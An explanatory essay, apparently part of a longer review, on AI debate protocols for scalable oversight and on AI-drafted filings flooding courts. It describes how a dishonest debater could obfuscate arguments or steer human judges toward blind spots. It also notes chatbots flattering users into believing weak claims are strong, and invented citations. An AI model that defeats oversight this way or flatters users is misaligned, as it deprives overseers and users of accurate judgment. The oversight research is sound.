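*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) returns to splitting claims into parts but no longer requires anyone to locate the flaw. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true. The prover then splits the claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover picks a part whose probability it disputes as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. After several rounds, the parts are simple enough for a human to judge.

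The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error. In the last round, the protocol measures the error against the human's answer. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts.

In the 100-step example, the estimator reports that the claim is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step has a 99% chance of being true. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is mistaken. If it picks a step at random and claims that 99% is too low, it gains one point in the 99 cases out of 100 when the step is true and loses 99 points in the other case, so on average it gains nothing. An estimator whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty about where the flaw is can therefore avoid losing,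 on average, to a prover that can't locate the flaw either.

Most arguments don't allow such a simple estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator, using only moderately more computation than the prover, can always give probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. Their bound on the extra computation grows roughly eightfold with each part added to a split, so the prover must split claims into only a few parts at a time.

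The same method would let a dishonest estimator defeat some true arguments. Suppose the prover knows that all 100 steps are true. The estimator can still say that the claim is false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. Every probability should be 100%, but the prover can collect only one point for the error, so the estimator loses almost nothing by denying a true claim.

To prevent this, an honest prover must find a stable way of splitting the claim, in which small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. The researchers measure this stability with a number, ρ. If each part's probability is wrong by at most some small amount, the probability of the whole claim can be wrong by at most ρ times that amount. A chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. By contrast, suppose that 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works and the claim is that most studies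 do. At least 150 of the 600, or one in four, would have to be wrong to bring the share down to half, so ρ is 4.

The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover has no stable way to split it. An honest estimator can win on average against a false claim even if the prover's split is unstable. The protocol therefore guards against false claims but rejects some true ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original preprint's definition of stability.

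Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments to be stable, with a small ρ, because they combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as empirical science does. This is more plausible when several witnesses support the same account and the case could hold up without one of them than when the case depends on one signature. In a contract where any passage could cause a ruinous loss, like the one in the 2023 paper, ρ would be as large as the number of passages, which is close to the opposite extreme.

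In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover can face an estimator of any size, provided that the prover can answer its own subclaims and split the claim stably. An honest estimator needs at least as much computing power as the prover, and the proof assumes somewhat more. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists, because its method of constructing one requires the correct answers. For real training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that it can keep up with the prover's current strategy. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and assumes that the human's answer in the last round is correct.

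### Random checks by a weaker critic

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer splits its claim into parts and answers each one. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, weighted by how much each part matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that part until a human can judge it.

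If the claim is false, a critic choosing at random picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ. This guaranteed minimum shrinks with every round of splitting.

| What the conclusion requires | ρ | Chance of picking a false part, one round | Chance after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps to be true | 100 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A majority of 99 papers, when 50 support it | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
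| All 4 steps to be true | 4 | 25% | 1 in 64 |
| A majority of papers, when two-thirds support it | 4 | 25% | 1 in 64 |

Running the debate many times makes up for the low chance of catching the proposer in any one debate. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds of splitting, about 3,100 debates give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. By comparison, if each claim had 99 parts, checking all of them through five rounds would take 9.5 billion judgments.

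The critic only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to calculate the sensitivity and choose at random. Because it doesn't need to know which parts are false, it could be much weaker than the proposer. An honest proposer must still find a split with low sensitivity and answer every part correctly, but if it does, no critic strategy can defeat it. Li and colleagues also prove their guarantee for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate offers one only on average. Like the earlier protocols, theirs treats human judgment as the standard of truth.

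In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a single AI system proves its answer to the judge without an opponent, so parity between debaters is irrelevant. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments, or if those judgments follow a particular algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity. So an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any small part may not need a well-matched opponent, and in some cases may not need an opponent at all.

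### How many human judgments a debate needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They found that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this amount grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For an input of a million bits, the judge reads around 20 bits of the debate by their estimate.

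The debaters do most of the judge's work. One debater works through the judge's decision procedure and records each result, and the other points to an alleged mistake. If the procedure has a million elementary steps, identifying the disputed step takes 20 bits. The judge then reads three more bits, one for the step's claimed result and two for its inputs.

This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake, and that the judge never makes one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few queries would be enough for debaters with limited computing power. Li and colleagues' result is less encouraging for claims that debaters must split into parts. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and there are d rounds, any reliable protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions needs a number of judgments proportional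 to ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that is about a thousand.

More checks also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a fallible person who questions a single AI system. The person accepts the system's claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. One example is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing requirements picked at random.

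Suppose a faulty schedule breaks 50 of its 1,000 requirements. The organiser needs to check 59 requirements at random to reduce her chance of accepting it to 5%. If she wrongly marks one satisfied requirement in 100 as broken, she will accept a perfect schedule only 55% of the time, compared with 94% if she makes that mistake once in 1,000 checks. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large one, but only if splitting the work makes each check sufficiently easier.

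### Judges with predictable blind spots

Random mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones, because asking more people reduces random error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open what happens in doubly-efficient debate when human judges are consistently wrong about some questions. Suppose a procedure has a million steps that call for human judgment, and people reliably misjudge one in 10,000. An honest proposer will record about 100 true answers that a human would reject, and a critic who can predict one of them will win. A proposer that records the wrong answers people would give can't be beaten this way, but its conclusion may be false.

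In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues that even when debaters are equally able, they can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but shared biases can make a group less accurate than its members.

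If seven jurors decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time. On a question that triggers a common bias, each juror might be right 40% of the time, which lowers the majority's accuracy to 29%. Carro and colleagues observed a related failure when copies of one AI model shared a false belief. Voting preserved the error, and larger panels did not help.

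Better debate rules can reduce systematic error only to a limited extent, because a debate is a short cut through a longer procedure. If the full procedure would reach the wrong answer, so will a debate that reproduces it faithfully. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore discusses partial remedies in the design of the procedure itself, including when to consult a human, whether to use counterarguments and how to train the judges. Training judges to look for contradictions might help. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, only two of the eight judges (25%) who based their decision on inconsistencies sided with the debater using a rhetorical device, compared with 63% of the others, but eight judges are too few to show that such training would work.

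The judge's blind spots also make inequality between the debaters matter again. In doubly-efficient debate, extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater only because the judge checks the disputed step correctly. If the judge misjudges some steps, a debater with more computing power can search more of the argument for such a step and test more ways of wording it.

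## Flooding the court with argument

A flood of claims or documents, unlike an obfuscated argument, can succeed even when every false claim is easy to refute, as long as claims take less time to make than to answer and the judge's time is limited.

### The arithmetic of unanswered claims

Suppose one side makes 100 claims, each of which takes two minutes to write and 20 minutes to rebut. Writing them takes three hours and 20 minutes, while rebutting them all would take more than 33 hours. An opponent with ten hours can rebut 30, which leaves 70 unanswered.

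In some competitive debating, especially in American schools and universities, many debaters speak extremely fast to fit in more arguments, and judges treat any argument the other team hasn't answered as conceded. Under that rule, the 70 unanswered claims stand, even if all 100 are false. If any one claim is enough to win, the first side needed only 31, which it could have written in about an hour, because its opponent had time to answer only 30.

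Courts rarely go this far, but some of their procedures come close. In American federal litigation, a party can send its opponent a list of statements to admit or deny, and any statement that gets no reply within 30 days normally counts as admitted. A self-represented litigant may not know this rule, while a lawyer can answer a long list quickly because a denial may take only one word.

A judge who doesn't treat silence as a concession has to check the unanswered claims herself. Suppose she has time to check five of the 100, chosen at random, and recognises any false claim she checks.

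| False claims among the 100 | Chance that she finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 97% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 5% |

Random checks work well against an advocate who makes many false claims, but badly against one who hides a single false claim among many true ones. If 99 claims are true and the only false one decides the case, a judge who checks a few at random will usually miss it. She would have to check 95 claims to have a 95% chance of finding it. An opponent who knew which claim was false could point it out, and the judge would need to check only that one. But if examining a claim takes 20 minutes, an opponent who has ten hours and doesn't know where to look can examine only 30 claims, which gives him a 30% chance of finding the false one.

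The judge also has to decide what to do when she finds a false claim. If she strikes out only the ones she finds, a filing with 50 false claims will lose two or three of them on average. If she rejects the whole filing, people will have a reason not to flood the court, but an honest litigant who makes five mistakes in 100 claims will have the whole filing rejected 23% of the time.

Flooding can reduce accuracy even when both sides do it equally. In the contest model, an equal fall in both sides' costs doesn't change the odds, but the judge in that model reads everything. If a real judge has time for 750 pages and receives 75,000, she can read only 1% and may never reach the page that would settle the case. She would then probably fall back on the burden of proof, which hurts the party that bears it.

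### Burying an opponent in paper

Before AI, flooding was mainly a tactic for parties with money. One method was to file many motions, which are requests for the judge to rule on a point before or during the trial. A motion may cost about as much to write as to answer, so this method depends on having the larger budget. If each motion costs both sides $5,000, an opponent with $20,000 can't afford to answer the fifth.

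A cheaper method is to flood the opponent with documents. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and a company that has to reveal a damaging memo can hand it over among thousands of useless pages. Copying them costs the company little, but the opponent has to pay somebody to read them. At a minute a page, one person working 40 hours a week would need almost 17 weeks to read the 40,000 pages in the McDonald's libel case.

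A company can also flood a court by suing thousands of people, even if each case involves few documents. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* notes that many defendants in eviction, debt and foreclosure cases never appear. A defendant who doesn't respond can lose by default, which leaves only the court to check the claim.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted a default judgment. They found major defects that should have prevented any judgment in 4% of the cases, inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded in 10%, and errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment in 32%. An audit of the paperwork would probably miss a defendant who had already paid but never came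 to court to say so.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

AI lets people flood a court with argument when they could never have paid to do so before. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. They also analysed 46 million docket entries, the items in a court's running record of a case, such as motions, replies, orders and hearings.

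| Measure | Before capable AI | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented share of cases | About 11% | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) |
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (mid-2025) |
| Sampled complaints with AI-generated text | 0.1% | 18.0% (early 2026) |

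Plaintiffs account for the growth. Self-represented plaintiffs filed about 19,700 cases a year before 2023 and 39,200 in fiscal year 2025, while the number of cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The self-represented share rose sharply in types of case that people without lawyers already often brought, such as civil rights and foreclosure, but hardly changed in fields such as patents. This pattern would fit with AI making complaints easier to draft without supplying a lawyer's other skills.

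By mid-2025, self-represented cases had 158% more early docket entries per court than before capable AI. Each case had 38% more entries, which implies that the average court had about 87% more of these cases. The increase in entries therefore came more from additional cases than from additional entries per case. It was also recent, since it averaged only 64% from late 2022 to mid-2025.

Docket entries are a rough measure of work. A 500-page filing and a one-line order each count once, and the totals include entries from the opponent and the judge.

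To look for AI text directly, Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, and it has too few from self-represented litigants because mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents to the archive it came from. Shah and Levy therefore suspect that AI text is more common than they measured.

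### How much of the rise AI explains

Shah and Levy say they haven't shown that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection gained access to the same chatbots at the same time, so they could compare courts only with their own past, not with a group of courts that chatbots hadn't reached.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that AI still gets too much credit for the rise in filings. It says that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that household debt was growing at the same time. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But they would appear in the figures as self-represented defendants, whose numbers fell.

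Georgetown Law offers a better alternative explanation for 2025. Federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of the public cut back sharply that year, and by October the consumer finance regulator had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions. People who might once have relied on an agency may have sued on their own instead. But the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the change of administration.

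Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar pattern in about 2.8 million federal cases. The share brought by self-represented plaintiffs was almost flat before ChatGPT's release and rose by about three percentage points a year afterwards. The increase remained after he adjusted for the court and the type of case. Like Shah and Levy, he doesn't claim to have identified the cause. AI probably explains a good part of the increase, since the timing and the types of case both fit, but neither study can show how much.

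In Vermont's federal court, AI made it cheap to sue, and the immigration agency's delays in deciding applications gave people a reason to do so. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that self-represented cases there jumped from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. In nearly all the new cases, immigrants wanted an order forcing the agency to decide their applications. Online guides told them to draft the complaint with Microsoft Copilot, pay a freelance lawyer $150 to review it, and file in Vermont because the court had a reputation for speed. Shah and Levy's national results hold when Vermont is excluded.

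Georgetown Law also distrusts the AI detector. It says Shah and Levy rely on a single working paper for Pangram's accuracy, that the paper didn't test legal documents, and that detectors tend to wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is a good answer to the worry about false alarms, but this doesn't show how much AI text it misses, particularly after paraphrasing. Georgetown Law wrongly treats all 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings.

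A November 2026 study of state courts supports some of this distrust. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their detectors on filings that cited non-existent cases, which AI had almost certainly written, and then found signs of AI in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, the finding also covers San Francisco and excludes debt collection. Shah and Levy studied different courts, but the result suggests that a detector with poor settings can miss a great deal of AI writing.

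The last criticism concerns the word "burden". Georgetown Law says that Shah and Levy blame poor people for using the one resource they can afford, and overlook a rise of nearly 8% in filings by parties with lawyers. The objection is reasonable, since a good claim is a proper use of a court's time. But someone still has to do the work, and it can affect the court, the opponent and the result in different ways.

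### The burden on the court

Self-represented cases finished about as quickly in 2025 as before the pandemic. Courts have therefore absorbed the extra work so far, but Shah and Levy's data can't show how. Judges and their staff may be working longer hours or giving each filing less attention, which would make errors more likely.

Judicial attention is hard to increase. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, and Shah and Levy note that the judiciary's guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with AI. Software could still help with checking. In tests by Worledge and colleagues, people who reviewed default judgments with an AI assistant made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time on the tasks that required the most searching through documents.

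Invented precedents are especially quick to produce and slow to check, because a chatbot can make one up in a second and the judge or the opponent then has to search for a case that doesn't exist. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) cites an estimate of 712 court decisions worldwide about such material, around 90% of them from 2025.

Judges were still complaining in September 2026, when three in Florida rebuked a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). Professional training evidently doesn't prevent lawyers from submitting such arguments.

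In October, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to litigants with irrelevant AI-generated submissions. Mach (2026) reports in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* that Griffin had seen a growing number of long, incomprehensible filings and suspected that AI had written at least some of them. Griffin warned that judges won't always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Shorter explanations save time, but a litigant with one good point among 40 bad ones may never learn whether the judge noticed it.

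### Judge Schiltz and the Sauve filings

A case in Minnesota shows how AI can multiply the work in a single dispute. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* report, Donald Sauve, 69, sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge after his divorce. His first complaint was handwritten and asked for $275,000. The federal court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction.

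Three months later Sauve sued again with help from ChatGPT and Claude. This time he submitted a neatly typed complaint and 50 more filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of precedents that supposedly supported him. The court had to read and catalogue each filing and enter it in the public record. Judge Patrick Schiltz then dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling.

Schiltz, whom TechSpot identifies as the chief judge of the federal district court in Minnesota, wrote that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to search them for a case. He ordered that any further filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice". He told the *Times* that he considered the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

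Sauve lost both times, so AI increased the work without changing who won. The order spares the court and the people he sued more of that work, but the court may also shred a good claim if he ever files one.

Sauve is also unusual because most people who appear to use AI are not repeat filers. Among the recent complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as probably AI-written, 79.4% came from people whose names had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. Some of these people may have sued in other courts or brought other kinds of case. Even so, an order against one persistent litigant can do little about thousands of people who each file once.

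### The burden on the opponent

Nobody has measured how much opponents spend on answering AI-written filings, so the evidence comes mostly from lawyers' accounts. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that lawyers describe a wave of self-represented lawsuits against mortgage servicers, the companies that collect homeowners' payments, with invented citations and long-discredited arguments. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* predicts that law firm partners will warn clients of a drawn-out fight with their next self-represented opponent. Lawyers who bill by the hour have some interest in giving that warning, though the rise in docket entries per case supports it.

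Many of these lawsuits end early, which limits the cost. Among the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's sample, 47.8% of those with AI-flagged complaints ended before the defendant had formally answered, compared with 39.0% of the rest. The defendant may still have paid a lawyer to write a motion to dismiss.

The effect on parity depends on who has to answer the extra arguments. A bank that has to answer more of a borrower's arguments loses some of its advantage, and the contest becomes more even. But people also use AI to sue former spouses and neighbours, who may have no more money than they do and no wish to be in court.

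Government agencies may find it hardest to keep up. Shah and Levy warn that a plaintiff's costs have fallen while an agency's cost of responding has not, so an agency could build up a backlog it can't process. In Britain, public bodies face the same problem with complaints outside court, according to TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*.

Shah and Levy also fear an arms race in which each side writes more because the other does. Docket entries rose by 23% in cases where neither side was self-represented, so the growth in paperwork isn't simply a reaction to self-represented litigants using chatbots. Lawyers may be using AI to write more against one another, which could give both clients more material to answer without giving either an advantage.

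### Who wins

The results of self-represented cases have changed much less than their number. Among cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before capable AI was available and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, formal losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

Losses fell and settlements rose, which Georgetown Law interprets as a possible sign that self-represented litigants are doing better. But a plaintiff also fails when the judge dismisses the case, and the combined share of losses and dismissals fell only from about 79% to 76%.

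Cohen-Sasson compared complaints filed since ChatGPT's release with one another. He flagged a complaint as probably AI-written if it had a high combined score for sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He set the threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT, some of which also exceeded it, so the flagged group includes some purely human writing. His main comparison left out complaints on the courts' standard forms, where AI is harder to detect.

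The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. Among the cases with a clear judgment for one side, flagged plaintiffs won three of 47 (6.4%) and the others won 8.4%, but the flagged group is too small for that difference to mean much.

Timing may account for some of the gap in dismissals. AI use grew throughout the period, so the flagged cases are probably more recent on average. Recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately short ones. Many of the slower cases, including some the plaintiffs may win, are still pending. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that later data could change the result.

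If the gap is real, it has at least three possible explanations, and Cohen-Sasson can't separate them. AI may add citations and formal language when the judge is looking for specific facts. Cheaper drafting may bring in people with weaker cases. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could persuade someone that a weak claim is strong. Under the second explanation, AI could still help everyone who uses it, because the weaker new cases could hide the improvement.

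Some litigants do seem to have benefited. Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge of a federal court in New York, has seen better complaints and more informed replies to motions to dismiss, along with some invented cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Amr Abouelmagd used ChatGPT to help write his motions in an international custody dispute with his former wife. In December 2025 a Supreme Court justice ruled in his favor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). But the ruling was a routine denial of an emergency request and neither parent had a lawyer, so the case is weak evidence of how AI would fare against a professional.

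Under the contest model, self-represented plaintiffs would be winning noticeably more often if AI had closed a large gap in effort, unless the new cases are much weaker than the old ones. So far, longer filings don't seem to have had the same effect as better representation.

The number of successes can grow even if the rate doesn't. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the additional plaintiffs may have had good claims that they would once have abandoned. Others may have had bad claims that the defendant settled to save money, as when a company pays $5,000 to avoid an expected $10,000 in defence costs. The court's records don't show which settlements were for good claims, and so made the legal system more accurate, and which were for bad claims and made it less accurate.

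Flooding may have its greatest effect on who wins in debt collection, where a defendant who doesn't respond loses by default. Georgetown Law points to evidence that corporate creditors are using AI in state courts. It also says that a handful of companies bring most of the predatory debt lawsuits and aim to win them by default. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that new civil cases in state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Contract disputes, which usually include debt collection, drove the increase, but court administrators don't know whether AI contributed. If AI led to another 100,000 default judgments with the same rate of major defects as in the Los Angeles audit, about 4,000 people would owe money under judgments that courts should not have granted.

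## Unequal access to capable AI systems

AI can make arguing easier for both sides of a dispute without helping them equally. In the contest model, each side's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their efforts, so an advocate can get a lot of help from AI and still fall further behind. Suppose one side starts with 30 units of effort and the other with 10, the same threefold imbalance as in the earlier example.

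| Effect of AI | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 3 | 70% |
| Adds 20 units to each side | 50 | 30 | 1.7 | 74% |
| Doubles each side's effort | 60 | 20 | 3 | 70% |
| Triples the stronger side's and doubles the weaker side's | 90 | 20 | 4.5 | 67% |

These numbers are invented, but lawyers and researchers disagree about which row comes closest to what is happening in practice.

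### Trials of AI help with legal work

The best evidence that AI narrows the gap comes from a trial with 59 law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asked them to draft a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a short memo advising a client. The researchers randomly chose who could use GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and graded the work without knowing who had used it.

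GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained the most. The strongest gained little or nothing, though their work didn't get worse. Strong and weak students saved similar amounts of time, so the time savings would do little to close a gap in how much each side could produce.

Later systems improved quality more reliably. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested two of them in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025): o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent, a legal research tool that bases its answers on legal sources. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each completed six tasks, two with each system and two without AI. Both systems significantly improved the quality of their work.

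Schwarcz also worked on a newer trial with about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised their overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early on did not weaken their later understanding of the legal principles.

Better models don't necessarily narrow the gap further. GPT-4 may have helped mainly the weaker students because its drafts were no better than what the strongest could already write. A model that writes better than even the strongest students might help all of them. The gap would almost disappear if they all handed in roughly what the model produced, but it could persist if skilled users got more out of the model than others did.

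These trials also had no opponent or judge, so they measured the quality of documents rather than who would win. Much of what separates a good advocate from a poor one is work other than writing. AI might help an inexperienced lawyer write a brief as good as a specialist's, but she might still be worse at questioning a hostile witness or lack the money to search for witnesses who support her case.

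The benefit of AI also depends on the type of tool. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Students finished 30% faster, with no measured loss of quality, when AI highlighted passages in the complaint. AI summaries alone did not improve speed or quality.

### AI in legal aid and public defence

AI can narrow the gap in real disputes only if lawyers for poor clients can use it well. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people paid AI tools for one to two months, and 90% said afterwards they had become more productive. Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* adds that only a quarter reported a medium or high increase. Participants judged their own productivity, and the study did not measure whether their clients got better results.

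Chien and Kim also gave a randomly chosen group extra support, including office hours and examples of how their peers used the tools. This group had significantly better outcomes than the rest, according to *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid*, a podcast from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States. Everyone had access to the tools, so the difference came from the extra support.

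Legal aid offices seem to have adopted AI at least as widely as the rest of the legal profession. The legal software company Everlaw reports in *Access to Justice AI landscape* that 74% of legal aid professionals use AI at work, compared with 37% of legal professionals in general. But the figures come from different surveys, and the 74% counts any use of AI while the 37% counts active use of generative AI, so the true difference may be smaller.

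*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a worse experience among public defenders in New Jersey. Experienced defenders gave a small set of relevant briefs to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and asked it 100 questions. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented citations, missed legal nuances and irrelevant padding.

An unreliable AI tool can be more useful to the side that already has more resources. A prosecutor and a defender using the same tool would presumably get equally bad answers, but the prosecutor might have more time to check them. If each answer takes 15 minutes to check, 100 answers take 25 hours, and an office with spare staff can find that time more easily than a defender with a full caseload.

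People without lawyers also face a legal obstacle. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, point out that American states forbid non-lawyers from applying the law to another person's circumstances. New York has a tick-box form for answering a debt lawsuit, but one box asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", the defence that a claimant waited unfairly long to sue. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court for an order protecting the volunteers from the state's rule. The trial judge granted the order, but an appeals court overturned it because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test.

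It is unclear whether an AI tool that gave the same help would break the rule, so a charity may not want to risk offering one. The creditor's lawyer can use AI on the same lawsuit without this risk. A defendant can still ask a general-purpose chatbot, but she may not know enough law to notice a wrong answer.

### AI as a multiplier of existing skill

Ralph Artigliere, David Horrigan and Rose Hunter Jones argue in *Force Multiplier?* (2026) that AI can widen the gap because it amplifies whatever competence its user already has. Artigliere is a retired Florida judge, Horrigan works for a legal software company and Jones is a partner in a law firm. They begin with older software that ranks documents by likely relevance. A party with this software could find the key documents early and plan its case around them. Courts wanted to know that the ranking method was sound, but they did not require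 both parties to have the software.

Generative AI gives a skilled user a larger advantage because it does more than rank documents. She can ask it to simulate her opponent's arguments, find contradictions in a witness's testimony or test several theories against the whole record before the other side has finished reading. Artigliere and colleagues add that a well-funded party can hire forensic experts to challenge a recording that AI may have fabricated, while a small firm or a self-represented litigant may have to accept it as genuine.

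They also blame some of the profession's rules. After lawyers filed briefs with invented citations, some courts and law firms banned AI or discouraged its use. Lawyers with training and technical support kept improving, while others avoided AI or used it secretly and without supervision. A ban can therefore widen the skill gap that made AI dangerous.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Artigliere and colleagues rely largely on their own professional experience and cases in which judges punished lawyers for careless use of AI. Those cases show that some lawyers use AI badly, but not that the gap in results between strong and weak advocates has grown. The article cites the GPT-4 trial as evidence that the gap can narrow if people receive training. But all the students in that trial were trained, so it can't show what happens to people without training. The legal aid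 study comes closer to testing the point, because its participants did better with support than with the tools alone.

### Uneven adoption at the US Supreme Court

TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* describes how Neal Katyal, one of the country's best-known advocates, used AI to prepare for *Learning Resources v Trump*, a challenge to President Trump's tariffs. Katyal, who had argued 54 cases before the Court, used a custom system built on the legal AI product Harvey. Its training data included every question the justices had asked at oral argument in 25 years. Katyal said in a TED talk that the system had predicted a path that might win over Chief Justice John Roberts, and that Roberts took that path.

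The justices have shown much less interest in the technology. Amy Coney Barrett said she did not use generative AI because it would be insecure. Clarence Thomas said of AI, "I don't even know what that is."

Using AI to predict judges' questions mainly creates a gap between advocates and judges. A model can learn from decades of public questions by Supreme Court justices, but it has much less material on most of the advocates, who have argued only a handful of cases there. An advocate who can predict the questions may give clearer answers, which would help the Court, but she may also have a smooth reply ready for the question that would have exposed the weakness in her case. If both sides could predict the questions equally well, they would be as evenly matched as before, but the judge would find it harder to test either of them.

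The transcripts are public, but building a custom system takes money and expertise. TaxProf Blog therefore warns that AI may entrench the advantages of repeat players and wealthy litigants. Katyal's case is weak evidence of that, because his opponent was the federal government, the Court's most frequent litigant. The blog also suggests Katyal may have overstated how much AI helped him prepare.

### The rising standard

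AI could also make both advocates much better without giving either an advantage. Curl and colleagues argue this in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as winning a case. AI makes outputs cheaper, but a client's outcome often depends on whether her lawyer's work is better than the other side's. When both sides improve, each therefore has to do more to get the same result. The contest model leads to the same conclusion when both sides' costs fall by the same proportion.

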